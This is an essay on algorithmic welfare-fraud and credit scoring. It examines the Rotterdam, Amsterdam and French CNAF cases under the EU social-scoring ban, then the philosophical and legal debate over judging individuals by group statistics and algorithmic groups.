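The trees could use 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighborhood, the length of the person's current or last relationship, and how many days the person had had money problems. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions. A WIRED article on the Pulitzer Center's website quotes a note that one woman's "clothing, makeup, and/or hairstyle" were unsuitable for a job application. Such notes affected the fraud score. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among the inputs, but about 20 inputs concerned language.

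Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to provide bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, presumably to find out who lived there. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

The city said it wanted to find unreported changes early, before people were overpaid and had to repay the money. "The longer this takes, the more unpleasant the outcome for the resident concerned," it told the reporters. This is a good reason to check people's records, but it doesn't explain why the city needed information about how they dressed.

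### What the reporters found

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined the model with WIRED. Its reporters had asked governments across Europe for the code, data and models behind such scores. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam supplied the trained model. The city withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but it mistakenly left the real records, without names, in the same file. The reporters used these records for their tests and decided to delete them after publication.

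They tested how a trait affected the scores by changing it in the records. For gender, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. They counted a person as flagged if the new score would have been in the top tenth of the original scores.

| Groups compared | How much likelier the model was to flag the first group | Method |
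|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times | Changed only the language inputs |
| Women and men | 1.25 times | Changed only gender |
| People with and without money problems | More than 2 times | Compared the original records |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times | Changed several traits |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times | Changed several traits |

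Parents were also overrepresented among those flagged, but mostly because of other traits that parents tend to share. Having one child had only a small effect by itself.

Age affected the score most, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The model therefore in effect scored thousands of young people using the records of those 52.

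The reporters did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. Even if those groups had more recorded violations, the city might have found more because it had investigated them more closely. Some of its earlier investigations had started with anonymous tips, and others had targeted whole groups, such as young men in one neighborhood.

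According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. When Rotterdam chose people at random, it found a violation in about 21 percent of cases. A 50 percent improvement would raise that to about 32 percent, so roughly two-thirds of the people the model selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for such an intrusive system.

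Rotterdam accepted the main findings. It had changed the inputs four times without getting rid of the bias, and now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. According to another WIRED article on the Pulitzer Center's site, the city had paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results.

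### Whether the ban would cover Rotterdam's score

Rotterdam's model would meet most of the ban's conditions. It was an AI system that ranked people by their personal characteristics, using data collected over months or years. The ranking largely determined who was investigated, and an investigation is unfavorable treatment in the Commission's sense even if it finds nothing.

It is less clear whether the data came from an unrelated context. The welfare office had collected much of it for its own work. For example, it recorded people's Dutch skills because recipients must learn the language or risk losing benefits. Nearly all the data was related if "context" means dealings with the welfare office. But if it means checking for fraud, a caseworker's opinion of a woman's makeup was unrelated, because it was meant to help her find a job. The Commission's examples support this narrower reading.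 In one, an agency is prohibited from using workplace performance to predict benefit fraud, and a remark about makeup is even less relevant to fraud than that.

The city could also argue that the treatment was proportionate. A request for bank statements is a small burden, and Rotterdam also investigated some people at random, regardless of their behaviour. Benefit cuts and repayment demands were based on what investigators found, not directly on the score. But a home visit is a serious intrusion, and being young or speaking poor Dutch is not misconduct. A model that barely beats chance is also a weak reason to send an investigator to someone's home.

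In the Commission's closest example of a clearly prohibited system, a tax authority scores parents for child-benefit fraud, and many lose their benefits and fall into debt. The example resembles the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Rotterdam's score had milder consequences, so it is harder to decide whether the ban covers it.

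The ban is not meant to affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, but it is doubtful that Rotterdam's was lawful. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high risk based on language indirectly discriminates by origin. The ban would probably stop the city from using this model again. A score based only on income, savings and household members would probably still be allowed, even if it selected many of the same people.

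The ban in Article 5(1)(d) might also apply. It prohibits AI systems that predict crimes solely from a person's profile or personality traits, because people should be judged on their actual behavior. Welfare fraud can be a crime, but Rotterdam's model was also meant to find honest mistakes, so it is uncertain whether it counts as predicting crime.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, follows the development of Smart Check, a model that scored new welfare applications. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home. Caseworkers later chose whom to investigate, but more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city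 wanted to check only the people who needed it. The city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city took more precautions than Rotterdam had:

- It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes.
- It chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score.
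- It consulted its data-protection officer, an outside privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.
- It completed data-protection and human-rights assessments, which Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public register, lists.
- It tested the model for bias and compared it with its own caseworkers.

The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients. The council got the city to drop some inputs but opposed the whole project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that caseworkers already screened every application, so the model would replace one form of suspicion with another.

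### Choosing what counts as fair

Amsterdam had to decide what it meant by a fair model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
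| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because about 47 of every 100 Dutch applications in these data warranted investigation, compared with about 60 of every 100 non-Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, making an imperfect model equal by one measure generally makes it unequal by another. The difference between the groups may not be real, since the city admitted that deciding which cases warranted investigation was subjective.

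Amsterdam chose to equalize the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations. It retrained the model after reweighting past cases. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more to cases that had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. In tests on earlier applications, this nearly eliminated the gap in that measure between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and the model became less fair to parents.

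### Why Amsterdam stopped

From June to August 2023, the city ran the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows which group each process was more likely to flag by mistake.

| Process | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Retrained model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
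| Retrained model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the score needed for a flag could have fixed this, but the imbalance in the training cases does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, because the model wrongly flagged only some of the 1,600 applicants.

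Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify such a biased algorithm. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

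Stopping the model did not make the process fair. The city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases. But it gave up little by stopping, because in the pilot Smart Check was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers and found no more problems than they did.

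The social-scoring ban would probably have allowed Smart Check. Assets and earlier benefits are relevant to a welfare application, and a single application may not count as rating someone over time. The ban restricts which data an agency uses and how it treats people, but it doesn't require a model to make mistakes equally often for each group.

### The French family-benefits score

The French score covers far more people. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, analyzes data on more than 32 million people every month and calculates more than 13 million scores to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that is suing the fund, says in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that a low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

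This pattern could have an innocent explanation. Benefits that depend on income must be adjusted when income changes, so recipients have more chances to make a reporting error. Inspectors using a score that predicts errors well would then mainly investigate the poorest families. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether that is acceptable. They allow data that are relevant to allocating a benefit, which would include income, but their example of a prohibited child-benefit score also lists low income among its criteria.

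La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They relied on data-protection and discrimination law because the social-scoring ban had not yet taken effect. Ten more organizations joined in January 2026. In one filing, the organizations argue that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex. This may be hard to prove, because some single parents are fathers. A claim of indirect discrimination would avoid that problem but give CNAF more room to justify the score.

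The claimants say that France's Defender of Rights confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the court in October 2025, and that CNAF acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal study that year. CNAF replaced its 2018 model in January 2026 and published the new model's code on January 15. But La Quadrature du Net (2026) points out that the fund was using the old model when it made the challenged decision. The group asked for the old model's code on January 28.

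The claimants expected a hearing in spring 2026 and want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's top court. As of early December 2026, no ruling appears to be public. Almost two years after the ban took effect, no regulator appears to have announced a fine for social scoring.

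## Is it wrong to judge a person by people who resemble them?

Suppose 10 percent of the people in a segment default on their loans, and a lender refuses everyone in it. For every 10 people who would have defaulted, it turns away 90 who would have repaid. The lender may still be acting sensibly. If it earns $100 from each borrower who repays and loses $1,000 on each who defaults, it would earn $9,000 and lose $10,000 by lending to 100 people in the segment.

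Now suppose the lender also looks at payment records. Eighty of the 100 have always paid on time, and 4 of them will default. The other 20 have missed payments, and 6 of them will default.

| Policy | Loans made | Defaults | Good borrowers refused | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone in the segment | 100 | 10 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse everyone in the segment | 0 | 0 | 90 | $0 |
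| Lend to those with clean records | 80 | 4 | 14 | +$3,600 |

Carl belongs to a customer segment in which 10 percent of borrowers default, but he has always paid on time. A lender that knows only his segment would put his risk of default at 10 percent, and one that also knows his record would put it at 5 percent. Both figures are correct, because each describes a group that Carl belongs to. A third fact about him would put him in a third group with its own default rate. So a prediction can be accurate for a group and still reveal little about whether one member will repay.

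If checking a record costs $20 per applicant, the lender still makes $1,600, but if it costs $40, the lender does better to refuse everyone. Part of the dispute is whether Carl can demand a check that costs the lender more than it earns.

### The right to be treated as an individual

People who object to this kind of judgment often say that everyone deserves to be treated as an individual. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives the example of an employer who hesitates to promote women, expecting them to leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men do. This seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving. A 2005 book review in Times Higher Education, *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, raises a similar question about football. If England's supporters are more violent than others, would banning all English spectators be unjust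 to the law-abiding majority?

American law partly supports the objection. According to *Statistical Discrimination* (Starr, 2023), the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let group statistics excuse discrimination that would otherwise be illegal. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), for example, the Court ruled against a city department that had made women pay about 15 percent more than men into their pensions because women live longer on average, even though the department was right about the average.

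Starr adds that courts and professions often ignore the principle. For example, some diagnostic formulas in medicine make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with the same symptoms. The principle also applies only where discrimination is otherwise illegal, so it would not help Carl if his segment were people who shop at discount stores.

Taken literally, the objection would rule out almost every prediction, including one based on Carl's payment record. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson gives a more careful version in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He argues that the duty to treat people as individuals requires respect for their autonomy, meaning their capacity to shape their own lives, but does not require anyone to stop generalizing.

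In practice, this means a decision maker should give reasonable weight to whatever evidence she can reasonably get about how a person has used that capacity so far, and should avoid treating the person's future choices as if a group had already made them. A lender that ignores Carl's years of payments and looks only at his postcode fails the first requirement, and Hinsch's employer probably fails the second. In a later book, Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects the personhood of the people it disfavors.

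This account is harder to apply to software, which has no attitude toward anyone. The people who design and use a score do have attitudes, but a lender that skips a $40 check may be saving money rather than showing disrespect. Eidelson's answer depends on what evidence counts as *reasonably* available, and in lending, people usually disagree about that.

### Schauer's reply that all judgment generalizes

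Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar then at Harvard, defended generalization in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He told the Harvard Gazette (2003) that his book went against the prevailing view that deciding case by case is always better. His model is insurance. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he calls generalization the industry's "stock in trade" and notes that most people accept it when insurers set drivers' rates. He also thinks lawmakers can reasonably single out pit bulls because the breed is more likely to attack. According to the review *Generalizing Disability*, he considers classification inevitable and sometimes desirable.

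His most important argument is that judging people by their own past is also a generalization. If a lender refuses Ruth because she missed two payments last year, it is assuming she will behave like other people who missed payments and then missed more. Without some such assumption, the lender couldn't use her record to predict what she will do next. On this view, an "individual" assessment combines more stereotypes than usual.

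Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of an eavesdropper who hears one person call another "sweetie" and concludes that they are a couple. The remark is evidence about these two people, but it supports the conclusion only because people who talk that way are usually couples. Purely statistical evidence can also support a conclusion more strongly than individual evidence like this. Liu and Liang raise these problems in order to answer them, and they still think respect for individuality requires individual evidence.

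Schauer is right that judging people by their own records also involves generalizing. But this does not answer Eidelson, who accepts generalization and asks whether it leaves room for a person's choices. The pit bulls show the difference, since nobody owes a dog respect for how it has chosen to live. Car insurance is also an easy case for Schauer, because drivers in a risky group usually pay more but still get insured, whereas the 90 good borrowers in the lending example get no loan.

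### Where judgments by resemblance still differ

Even if every judgment generalizes, some use much more of the available evidence than others. For the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating people as individuals means judging them on the right kind and amount of evidence. In the table, checking payment records cuts the number of good borrowers refused from 90 to 14. The Finnish tribunal's demand for individual assessment is best understood as a call for more evidence of this kind.

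More evidence is not always better, though, because the kind of evidence must matter too. If only the amount mattered, the company that had collected the most data about Carl would be treating him with the most respect.

Carl had some control over his own payments, and he can improve his record by continuing to pay, but he has no control over whether people who resemble him pay their debts. This is a good reason to give his own record more weight, even though people can miss payments because they fall ill or lose their jobs. But control doesn't make a criterion fair. CompuCredit's customers could have protected their credit limits by staying away from marriage counselors, and that made the company's rule worse.

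Judgments also differ in whether they add to a disadvantage that someone already suffers unjustly. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) recounts her example of an insurer that knows victims of domestic abuse have higher health costs later. Hellman argues that the insurer should not use this information, even though it is accurate and the insurer had no part in the abuse. Judging loan applicants by their college can raise the same problem if earlier discrimination helps explain why that college's graduates struggle to repay.

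Larry Alexander, another legal scholar whom Wachter discusses, thinks this asks too much of the insurer. He argues that society should repair past injustice through reparations, and that decision makers should not have to ignore accurate statistics in the meantime. He has a point about cost, since a company that gives up a useful predictor alone may lose money to rivals that keep it. But that is a better reason to bind all insurers by law than to let the victim keep paying while everyone waits for reparations.

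Scores can also create the disadvantage they predict. If a lender marks Ruth as risky and charges her more, the higher payments make her more likely to default, and her default then looks like proof that the score was right.

### Discrimination by association

Sandra Wachter, a law scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, has made two arguments for widening legal protection. One, in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2019), concerns people whom advertisers treat as members of a protected group without knowing whether they belong to it. Platforms often sort people by their assumed interests, or "affinity". A company can then claim that assuming someone is interested in gay culture, for example, is not the same as guessing their sexuality.

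Wachter would answer with the idea of *discrimination by association*, which occurs when someone is treated significantly worse because of a connection to a protected group, even if they aren't a member. Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives the example of someone with many LGBTQ+ friends on Facebook. An advertiser might infer the person's sexual orientation from these friends and withhold an offer. Under Wachter's proposal, the person could complain without revealing their orientation, whether or not the guess was right.

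The EU's top court has accepted versions of this idea. In *Coleman* (2008), it ruled that an employee could claim disability discrimination if her employer had treated her badly because her child was disabled. *CHEZ* (2015) is even closer to scoring, because it involved a company that judged a customer by her neighbors. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at least six meters above the ground throughout a mostly Roma district because it suspected people there of tampering with them. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter, and the court held that EU law against ethnic discrimination could protect her too.

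Wachter's argument is strong because, if only members of a group could sue, a company could escape liability whenever its software misclassified someone. The researchers whom data brokers wrongly labeled as Hispanic would have no claim, even if a company had denied them an offer because of the label.

It is harder to say how close the association must be. Someone who listens to two Spanish-language singers has some connection to an ethnic group, but so do many other people. The weaker the connection, the more the case resembles ordinary indirect discrimination, which a company may be able to justify. Wachter also acknowledges that companies' secrecy makes such cases difficult to prove.

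### Groups that match no protected trait

Discrimination by association still requires some link to a protected group. Wachter's second argument is about people with no such link. Her term *algorithmic groups* covers two kinds of group that software may use. Some are easy to understand but have no legal protection, such as dog owners and video gamers. Others make little sense to people, such as users with a similar pattern of mouse movements.

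Wachter cites Dutch insurers that charged more for apartments whose addresses had certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. She reports that lenders can consider how fast an applicant scrolls through a website and whether they use capital letters in a form. Existing law may apply if such a criterion tracks ethnicity or sex, but otherwise a person who is denied a loan because of it generally has no discrimination claim.

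Europe's top court is unlikely to fill this gap by itself. It has declined to recognize sickness as a protected trait, and it recognizes obesity only when it amounts to a disability. In *Parris*, it also refused to create a new category by combining age and sexual orientation. Dog owners have a much weaker case than any of these claimants.

Wachter therefore argues from the purpose of the law. She thinks discrimination law exists largely so that people can pursue education, work, housing and other basic goods on fair terms, and that it distrusts decisions based on traits they can't change. Algorithmic groups can have the same effect as such traits, which she calls *artificial immutability*. It has five sources:

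- the company hides the group or how it uses it;
- the company describes its criteria too vaguely for anyone to act on them;
- the criteria keep changing;
- the data come from behavior that people do not control or notice, such as eye movements;
- ordinary language has no concept for the group.

Wachter's theory explains why disclosure may not be enough. An applicant who learns that software scored her eye movements still cannot plan how to improve them. Wachter would accept some criteria that people can't control, such as good eyesight for pilots, if they have an intuitive or proven connection to the decision. She also wants criteria to be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable.

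Wachter sets out many of the objections herself. Dog owners have no history of oppression, and a lender can count dog ownership against them without thinking they are worth less than other people. Discrimination cases usually compare a claimant with someone who was treated better, but the right comparison is hard to find when software has assembled the group from thousands of signals. Such groups may also last only briefly, and the same person could be harmed by being in one and benefit from being in the next.

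A broad version of the theory would also have courts review almost every criterion a business uses, because nearly every prediction relies partly on something people can't control. That might draw attention away from race and sex, where the history of discrimination is worst. Wachter's exception for a proven connection limits this, but how much depends on what counts as proof. She is skeptical of mere correlation, which is usually the strongest evidence lenders have.

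Her best answer is that a person refused a loan because of an apartment number loses the same loan as someone refused because of ethnicity. That is true of a single loan, but people who face ethnic discrimination from one lender also tend to face it from the next lender and the next landlord, while an apartment number matters only to companies that use it. The case for protecting an algorithmic group is therefore strongest when many companies buy the same score, because its members can then also be turned down by one company after another.

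### The debate over *The Scored Society*

The American law professors Citron and Pasquale had addressed some of these questions several years earlier. In *The Scored Society* (2014), they criticized credit scores as secret, arbitrary and more damaging to women and minorities. As evidence of arbitrariness, they cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points among the three main credit bureaus. Some of these large differences may come from the bureaus holding different data rather than from bad formulas.

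They proposed to borrow from *due process*, the procedures that the US government must follow before it takes away someone's liberty or property. They accepted that the Constitution does not impose these duties on private credit bureaus, but thought the bureaus had enough power over people's lives to justify similar ones. Their main safeguards were:

- people could inspect and correct the data about them and learn where it came from;
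- the FTC could examine the data, code and programmers' notes behind a score, and test it for bias and arbitrary results;
- scoring systems would need licenses and audits before anyone used them in critical areas such as employment, insurance and health care;
- each system would keep a record of the inferences behind a person's score;
- people could try out changes to their credit history and see how their score would respond.

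To illustrate the last proposal, they imagine a woman with a bill that is 30 days overdue. She can pay it in another 40 days by working overtime, or immediately with a very expensive payday loan. If waiting would lower her score by 5 points, she should wait, but if it would lower it by 100, she might take the loan. Without the software, she has to guess how many points she would lose.

Credit bureaus object that people would game a score they understood. Citron and Pasquale concede that if everyone learned the best number of credit accounts was four, people desperate for a loan would open or close accounts to reach it. But Citron and Pasquale point out that most evidence of good credit is hard to fake, and that the risk of gaming is no reason to hide the formula from the FTC.

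Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, replied in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014) by asking which of these harms are really discrimination. If a bureau mixes up files at random, for example, it harms people of every race and sex, and accurate files would help them more than a discrimination lawsuit.

Zarsky returned to the theory in a later article that Wachter discusses. Many accounts of discrimination require one side to have power over the other, and he doubted that a single encounter gives a bank such power over a customer, unless the customer has nowhere else to go. He also doubted that groups that form and dissolve so quickly could suffer lasting domination. Some harms, such as a slightly higher price, might seem too small to count, though he recognized that even a small difference can matter symbolically.

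Citron and Pasquale answered him in *Promoting Innovation While Preventing Discrimination* (2014). They clarified their argument about discrimination but said it was only one of several grounds for criticizing scores. They also thought existing legal doctrines might not be able to handle the problem, in which case lawmakers would have to change the law.

An example from their first article shows why the other grounds matter. A young woman can't find a job after college, which lowers an "employability" score that other employers use. She takes part-time work at a fast-food restaurant, and her credit score falls, perhaps because the model associates such jobs with risk. Firms that rate job candidates then label her a "non-innovator" and "waste", and she can't get full-time work. Her race and sex need not have played any part. Her situation also differs from Zarsky's example of a single encounter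 with a bank, because each rejection lowers the score that the next company sees.

Zarsky's distinction between discrimination and arbitrariness is still useful for choosing a remedy. The parity test that Sargeant and Magnusson proposed in 2025 could expose a credit model that overestimates one group's risk. But a model that made equally large mistakes about everyone would pass, even if its predictions were useless. The test therefore addresses only discrimination, and other rules would have to address arbitrariness.

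One such rule, in Germany's 2026 scoring law, requires credit bureaus to show that their data is relevant. This gives dog owners some protection without adding them to a list of protected groups. But a correlation could be enough to prove relevance. If people in apartments numbered 4A did default more often, a bureau could meet this requirement, and only the separate ban on address data would stop it from counting the apartment number against them.
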